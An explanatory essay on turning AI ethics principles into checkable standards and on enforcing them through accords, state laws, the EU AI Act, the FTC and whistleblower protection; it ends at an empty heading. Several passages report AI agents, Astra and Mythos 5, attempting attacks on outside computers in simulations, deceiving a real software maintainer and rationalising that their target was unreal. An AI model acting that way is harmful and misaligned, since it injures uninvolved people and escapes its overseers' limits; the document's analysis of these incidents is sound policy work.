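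## Turning ethical principles into standards that can be checked

An auditor can only check a developer against a written standard, and much of what organisations have written about AI ethics is too vague to serve as one. Few developers would object to the principle that AI should avoid harm, but an auditor would struggle to prove that a company had broken it. More specific texts cover fewer of the things people care about.

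### From broad principles to company frameworks

The best-known set of principles comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in May 2024, contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI. Under the safety principle, systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that misbehaves. The principles are not legally binding, but the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse them, including the European Union. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the UN agency's members adopted in November 2021, is also voluntary but more specific in places. It rules out using AI for social scoring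 or mass surveillance and calls for protecting whistle-blowers.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared AI ethics guidelines published by companies, governments and researchers. They found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed considerably on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

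Professional codes apply to individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, has a code (ACM, 2018) that tells members to avoid harm, such as unjustified damage to property. Members must also report signs of danger. Under the code, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". Read strictly, this rule covers every frontier model. The ACM can revoke membership for a serious violation, but programmers don't need to be members to work.

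Management standards apply to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks to people and society, keep records and correct failures. A private certifier can check these requirements and issue a certificate. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* covers similar ground under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. NIST released it in January 2023, added a supplement on generative AI in 2024 and was revising the main text in 2026.

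The most specific texts are the safety frameworks in which developers tie their precautions to what tests show a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the "critical" level if it could open up new routes, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development. OpenAI's pause in some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 followed this pattern. An outsider with access to the test results could check much of this. However, OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and the framework lets them relax the requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without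 comparable protection.

### Working "avoid harm" down to a test

The table turns two principles into requirements that an auditor could check. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Avoid harm | Be honest with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Release no agent that attacks people or computers outside its authorised task | Make no public claim about a model that the company's records do not support |
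| Responsible person | The executive who approves releases | The executive who signs the launch report |
| Indicator | Share of simulated scenarios in which the agent attempts such an attack | Number of important claims that a reviewer cannot trace to a record |
| Threshold | 95% upper limit of 1% | None at launch, and later errors corrected within five working days |
| Evidence | Records of at least 300 different scenarios, some of them repeated by an outsider | A register that links each claim to its test and includes unfavourable results |
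| Consequence of failure | No release with internet access until the agent passes new scenarios | A correction as prominent as the original claim |

Harm is too broad to test all at once, so the first step is to pick one kind. Attacks on strangers' computers fall within the ACM's definition, and AISI's July incident showed that agents attempt them. A complete standard would need a similar column for every other harm that matters, from leaked medical records to bad advice for suicidal users.

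UNESCO asks governments to ensure that responsibility can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. Naming the company would be enough, but then no individual would have much to lose by approving a bad release, so the standard should require a named executive. That executive also needs the power to delay a launch, and preferably a bonus that does not depend on the launch date.

The indicator comes from AISI's simulations. By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets a 1% limit on attempted attacks takes about 300 different scenarios without one. AISI's 100 scenarios would have been too few for that, but they were enough to show that Astra exceeded the limit, since it attempted an attack in 29% of its runs. The records should also include how often the agent recognised that it was in a simulation.

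The figure of 1% does not follow from the principle. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower than in simulations designed to provoke attacks, but if customers gave an agent a million tasks a day and it attacked someone in one of every 100,000, there would still be ten attacks a day. Somebody has to decide whether the agent's benefits justify that. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the requirements derived from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

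Exceptions require judgement too. The ACM's booklet describes an imaginary web host, Rogue, that shelters criminals and ignores every request to stop. Security experts write a self-spreading program to destroy the criminals' services, although it might also damage innocent customers' data. The ACM concludes that the attack can be consistent with its code of ethics if the experts take precautions against that damage. The duty in the table would forbid an AI agent to do the same, and for now that seems right. Mythos 5 repeatedly found bad reasons to believe that its human target was not real, so an agent allowed to attack whenever it judged the cause good enough would probably attack too often. The people who run the agent can make the exception themselves and take responsibility for it.

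A reviewer can check part of a company's honesty by comparing each claim with a record, but a company can also mislead people with accurate figures. The tests that DeepSeek chose for its V4 model made it look much closer to the best American models than CAISI's tests did, yet every score in both sets could be correct. A reviewer would have to judge whether the overall impression was fair, and two honest reviewers might disagree. They would also have to decide how much the public should know. The ACM's code calls for full disclosure of a system's limitations to "the appropriate parties", and for a working jailbreak those parties are the developer and perhaps the government, at least until somebody has fixed it.

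### Certified paperwork and unsafe products

A company can fully meet a management standard and still sell a dangerous product. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. Under this standard, the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It compares its precautions with a reference list but can omit items if it records a reason. Managers it designates then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

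Suppose a developer decides that an agent may attack outsiders in up to 40% of simulated runs. The developer documents the limit, trains its staff, tests the agent, records a rate of 29% and has a manager accept the remaining risk. The standard provides for each of these steps. A good certifier would probably object, because the developer must also assess the consequences for individuals and society and comply with the law. But the standard contains no figure the certifier could cite.

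*ISO 42001 requirements explained*, by the certification company TÜV NORD, also distinguishes between managing AI well and designing a particular system, a distinction buyers may miss. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had gained accredited certification, which it called "independent validation" of its framework for handling risks. Eighteen months later, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test. The certificate was not necessarily wrong, because it covered Anthropic's management system and not the behaviour of a model that did not yet exist.

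Management standards are still useful. A company that keeps no records has no evidence to show an auditor, and one that has not decided who can stop a launch may fail to stop an unsafe one in time. Their weakness would be smaller if certificates stated the company's risk limits and each model's latest results against them. A customer who read "limit 40%, result 29%" would know how much assurance the certificate gave.

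### Mittelstadt's four objections in 2026

In a 2019 paper, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

The first is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mainly owe such duties to shareholders. This has changed little, even though Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but the public cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong. The people at risk may not be customers, as with the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived, who had no relationship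 with Anthropic.

Medicine also has a long professional history, and some of its rules came out of disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other American abuses. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had not been through anything comparable. The incidents of summer 2026 were far less terrible, but within months they had led both AISI and Anthropic to restrict internet access during tests. These are still only the policies of two organisations, and no professional body can impose them on others.

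Mittelstadt's third objection, the lack of proven methods for putting principles into practice, is now the most outdated. *From What to How* (2019) also found a large gap between principles and practice, and attributed it partly to subjectivity and a lack of standards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that a company's internal auditors check each system against its declared principles before launch. Testers can now make such checks fairly well for hacking, but less well for biological misuse and for actions that agents take unprompted.

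Better tests do not help much when people disagree about what a principle means. Fairness in hiring, for example, could mean that a model selects equal shares of men and women, or that it has equally low error rates for both. If the two groups' qualifications differ in the data, a useful model generally cannot meet both definitions, and no benchmark can show which one is right. Mittelstadt expected such conflicts.

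Doctors can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim, but Mittelstadt found few comparable forms of accountability for AI developers. Companies now face more accountability, including possible fines from the EU AI Office, but individuals do not, because nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but he also wanted ethics to focus on organisations instead of individual wrongdoers. Focusing on organisations suits frontier AI better, since hundreds of people may work on a model and few of them can stop its release.

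His conclusion that principles alone are not enough still holds. But the comparison with medicine probably makes a shared aim look more necessary than it is. Airlines compete for profit and have nothing like a doctor's duty to a patient, yet flying is very safe, largely because regulators set detailed rules and can ground aircraft. Strong accountability could achieve much of the same safety for AI, even if developers never agree on a common aim.

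### Whether reading a code changes decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 short scenarios, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers.

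Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution to legal levels only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

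The experiment does not prove that codes are useless. Both groups had heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the study measured only what the code added to that message. It was also too small to detect a modest effect. In the scenario about reporting a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option. In groups this size, that 12-point gap is compatible with a true difference from about −6 to +31 points. The participants were also answering a questionnaire, not doing a job with a real manager pressing them to finish.

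Other research on codes of ethics has had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields that found people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found merely having a code made no detectable difference. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. None of this research tested staff at today's AI companies, but it suggests that a developer's published code is weak evidence about its conduct unless the company can also show that it has acted on violations.

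Real cases may influence people more than rules do. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to write the software (*p* = 0.013). The students were not randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, so those who follow such news may simply be more careful. But cases are easy to teach, and several now involve AI developers.

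### Ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means publishing principles to look responsible and discourage regulation without changing what they do. Mittelstadt finds the charge hard to dismiss. A developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code, and doing so can immediately improve its reputation and give legislators a reason to wait. However, his paper does not measure how long any law was delayed, and legislators often delay for other reasons.

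Defenders of voluntary standards reply that these often become law. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Texas's safe harbour relies on NIST's framework for generative AI. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises by a few developers, and California's 2025 law now requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it.

A voluntary code may delay a law for five years and then supply most of its wording, so both sides can be right about the same text. The companies that helped write the code would benefit from both the delay and their influence on the law. California's law lets developers decide much of what their frameworks contain, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. When a company offers a code as a reason not to legislate, officials could ask whether it would accept the same text as a binding rule. If it refuses, it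 should have to say which sentences it objects to.

### Who should write the standards

Each possible author knows something that the others don't, and each has interests that could distort the result.

| Author | Knows most about | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | How their models and safeguards work | Freedom to launch, and rules that burden rivals at least as much |
| Professional bodies | Good practice in daily work | Status for the profession and control over who may practise |
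| Governments | Secret threats, and what the law can enforce | Security and economic growth, and credit with voters |
| The public | Which harms people suffer and which risks they would accept | Protection, along with cheap and useful products |

Organizations that write AI principles and standards usually consult a wide range of interested groups. The OECD's expert group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. NIST published several drafts of its framework for comment and held workshops. Open processes like these make it harder for one company to write the rules, though companies can usually afford to send more people to more meetings than other groups can. ISO sells its standards, so the public may not see the finished text.

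Mittelstadt points out that a more varied group has to look for agreement at a more abstract level. A committee that includes a trade union, a chip maker and a defence ministry can quickly agree on "accountability" but might never agree on a numerical threshold. So it may be better to give each participant the steps it is suited to. Members of the public, perhaps chosen by lottery and paid for their time, could help decide which harms a standard must cover. Companies and outside testers would propose indicators, since they know what they can measure. Professional bodies would write the duties of individual engineers, including when to refuse an instruction.

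An elected government should set the threshold, with technical advice from its safety institute. The threshold determines how much risk strangers must bear for the sake of a product, and a developer that sets its own can choose one that its next model already meets. Governments will sometimes set it badly, through ignorance or industry pressure, but voters can replace them, which they cannot do with a company's risk committee.

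## Enforcing ethical standards on developers

In the United States, most of the standards that frontier developers follow are still voluntary promises. A company cannot be fined for breaking most of them, but it may break the law if it lies about keeping one.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord sets out for companies training and deploying frontier models:

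- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from getting into technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure problems get fixed

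The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committee's deadline is less firm. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same January date.

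The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards for them to check. They have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date without a completed audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The best defence of this approach is its speed, since six rivals accepted the same four layers on one day after Congress had spent months failing to agree on a bill. Because the companies moved together, none had to fear falling behind the others. But Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign, and the signatories have no way to check on one another.

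Newsroom America's *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises Newsweek's harsher view that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. Even the signatories disagree about how much they have done. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

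Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal checking team would not have been enough, because the executives could have ignored its findings too. The board committee is the more useful safeguard, provided that the team reports to it directly.

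### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models, protect their weights and report their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024.

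The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four. Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and no other company scored more than two-thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the American testing institute.

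These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't say how would have scored zero, even though most of the commitments did not require publication. The scores can also overstate what a company did. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce them. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the companies would have done without promising anything. It does show that more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

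The latest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows both sets of results for the companies that signed the new accord.

| Company | Share of 2023 indicators met | AI Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
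|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | F |

The two measures put the companies in a similar order, but the Index depends much more on judgement, so a C+ is best read as the opinion of well-informed critics. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes an objection from the French developer Mistral, which came last, that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not answered the institute's survey.

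Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results, for instance through a report six months later. The accord fits its signatories better than its predecessor did, because all six build frontier models or the chips that run them. It is worse at letting the public check results, because no company has to publish what its auditor finds. In October the task force asked one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, to set up a way of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). This could fill part of the gap.

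### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also change a promise to avoid breaking it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set levels of model ability and the precautions each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

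The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives that argument some support, since one careful team among several reckless ones barely reduces the danger. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which outsiders can use, and METR has since published such reviews. But rivals were already racing when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because Anthropic might keep it even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless.

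Companies still do much of what they commit to in their voluntary policies, and a public policy gives staff and journalists something to cite. But it is fair to conclude that a voluntary policy binds a company only until its next version, and Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May. The companies' recent calls for a slowdown have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute notes that they depend on every major developer in several countries stopping at once, on terms that all could verify, and that no company has offered to stop first.

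### When a broken promise becomes illegal

American law does not generally punish a company for breaking its own ethics policy, but it does punish deceiving customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, which gives it some power over voluntary standards without any new law on AI.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that

- the company made a claim, or left out something important
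- this was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably
- the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, when the auditor has only read a policy document. A hospital might well choose the product because of that claim, so the FTC would have a reasonable case. It would have almost no case against a developer that says it "takes safety seriously", because nobody can prove that false. Dropping a pledge openly is also hard to challenge as deception, unless the company never intended to keep it or went on advertising it afterwards.

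The FTC can prove that a practice is unfair without showing that the company made a false claim. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits do not outweigh it. This test fits a dangerous product better than one that requires a false claim, but a developer with hundreds of millions of satisfied users has a strong defence that the benefits outweigh the injury.

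The FTC began investigating AI companies over safety in summer 2026. In mid-October it confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). This list suits a deception case well, because the FTC can check the companies' marketing claims against their incident records.

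On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. People at other AI companies, which the agency did not name, received similar demands. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that it might face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The subpoenas did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and the FTC had not announced a case against either company. But Anthropic has quarrelled with the administration all year, and Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so the agency will need to show that it treats OpenAI and others the same way.

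The FTC's powers have other limits. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its quickest way to get customers' money back. The FTC normally issues an order, often lasting 20 years, that sets out what the company must stop doing and what it must report. Each violation of the order can then cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. But seven years is a long time in AI. The law also mainly protects customers who believed a claim, not outsiders such as the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted.

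Enforcing claims also perversely puts the developers that publish the most detailed policies at the greatest risk of penalties, because a company that promises nothing specific cannot easily be caught lying. A law can correct this by requiring every large developer to publish a detailed policy.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

California was the first state to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which the legislature then amended to bring it closer to California's law. The table compares both laws with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

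| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be fined | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties if a model carries systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents |
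| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a developer must write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and publish a report with each new model. It has 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists four ways a large developer can incur a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement,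 failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework.

The last of these turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company can still change the promise. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. A company could therefore lawfully remove a pledge to pause from its framework, as long as it disclosed the change. The ban on misleading statements also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

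Enforcement depends heavily on how a developer's framework is drafted. A developer that writes its own rules can write ambiguous ones, and it will usually know better than the attorney general what it meant. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy.

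The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, so California will learn about disasters from these reports but not about most near misses. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. As under the FRONTIER Act, deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer. In July, Mythos 5 deceived strangers and hurt nobody, so its attack would probably not have qualified.

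Illinois has its own frontier safety legislation, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would override all three states' laws, but it had stalled by the end of September 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. Developers should check whether the laws are still in force, since Congress could attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill at short notice.

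The EU's AI Office can reject a company's safety framework as too weak, whereas California's attorney general can only check whether the company followed it. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a company to define the risk levels it will accept, test against them, let outsiders evaluate its models in most cases, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

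The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission is therefore more likely to start by demanding documents than by imposing fines, and a few months without fines would not prove that either the companies or the regulator is doing well.

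### Lawsuits

States can sue AI companies without an AI-specific law. Florida sued OpenAI in September 2026. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modelling their case on New Mexico's consumer protection suit against Meta. In March 2026, a jury in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The most the state could claim for one violation was $5,000, far below California's maximum under SB 53, but the jury counted tens of thousands of violations. For a product with millions of users, how violations are counted under a law can affect the total penalty more than the maximum for each one.

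Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, according to the Future of Life Institute. The claims allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. In an ordinary negligence case, the family has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the death. Both are difficult to prove because the company holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the model, and it can argue that many things contribute to a suicide.

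Strict liability would remove the first difficulty, because the victim would only have to prove that the product caused the harm, however careful the company had been. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that it might not work, could discourage open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The concern about open models makes sense, because a developer that gives its weights away cannot control what people do with them and earns little to cover the damages. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may also prefer to offer medical or legal services itself, so that it can supervise how people use the model.

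A compromise would apply strict liability only to harms that a closed model causes by acting outside its instructions, such as an attack on a stranger's computer. These victims have no contract with anyone and no way to protect themselves, and the developer is better placed than they are to prevent the harm. Courts would still have to divide responsibility between the developer and whoever was running the model.

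### Whistleblowers

All of these routes depend on someone finding out what happened inside a company, and employees usually know first. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not prevent certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's blog, notes that relief under SB 53 is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. An injunction might get someone their job back, but it would not compensate them for years of being unemployable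 in a small industry or for shares they lost by leaving.

Developers can use contracts to stop staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

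The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about AI companies in November 2025. Neither the Commission nor California offers whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so one violation could never pass that threshold. Even 30% of the maximum would be $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. The same share of a large European fine would be enough to retire on. Large rewards can attract false claims, but investigators can check a claim against the company's records before acting on it.

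### Boards, investors and customers

The accord relies on independent directors to make sure companies fix their problems, but directors' independence varies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who try to overrule him. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Before crediting a company with board oversight, a regulator should ask whether the committee can delay a launch and whether it has ever done so.

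Investors have a more direct legal remedy. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for materially false statements in its prospectus, and a buyer generally does not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. But a company can protect itself by disclosing the risks. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, Basu reports, includes a warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a shareholder who lost money in a disaster would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the danger. Shareholders' interests also match the public's only in part, because shareholders benefit if a company launches quickly and the harm falls on other people. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make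 such decisions harder.

Large customers can punish a developer faster than a court can, by taking their business elsewhere. But they punish whatever they dislike, which can include keeping to an ethical standard. Anthropic, for example, lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to lift its limits on military use, which covered autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The same dispute shows how hard it is for a developer to enforce standards on its customers. The Future of Life Institute recounts that journalists later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision is easy to satisfy, and a developer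 that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to take the customer's word that the rule was followed.

### What a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. Let *p* be the chance that a regulator detects and proves the violation, *F* the fine and *G* the gain. The fine deters the company when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

An imaginary developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion. If it skips a required test, it can launch 30 days earlier and gain $4 million a day, or $120 million in total. A regulator has a 20% chance of finding out and wins half of its cases, so *p* is 10%.

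| | Cap of $1 million | Cap of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected penalty | $100,000 | $150 million |
| Gain from the violation | $120 million | $120 million |
| Lowest *p* that would deter it | None | 8% |

Under the $1 million cap, the company would come out $119 million ahead even if the regulator were certain to catch it. The attorney general could multiply the fine by finding several violations in one launch, but at these odds of detection, would need 1,200 of them for the expected fine to match the company's gain.

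The fixed cap does not work much better for smaller companies. If every company's gain is 0.24% of turnover, as in this example, a $1 million fine would deter only those with a turnover below about $417 million, even if it were certain. SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with a turnover above $500 million. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, so the lowest *p* that deters stays at 8% whatever the company's size.

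But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the typical European fine were a fifth of the cap, or $300 million, the expected penalty would fall to $30 million, and the regulator would need a 40% chance of success to deter the same violation. Better detection would then deter more than a higher cap, which is another reason to spend money on inspectors and whistleblowers.

The formula also leaves out publicity. If news of a violation took 1% off the value of a company worth $1 trillion, its owners would lose $10 billion, far more than any fine in the table. California's law may therefore deter some violations despite its small penalties, if customers and investors care about what the attorney general finds. Nobody has tested whether they do. The incidents of summer 2026 were embarrassing, but they did not stop investors from considering a valuation of more than $2 trillion for Anthropic.

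### When the harm is catastrophic

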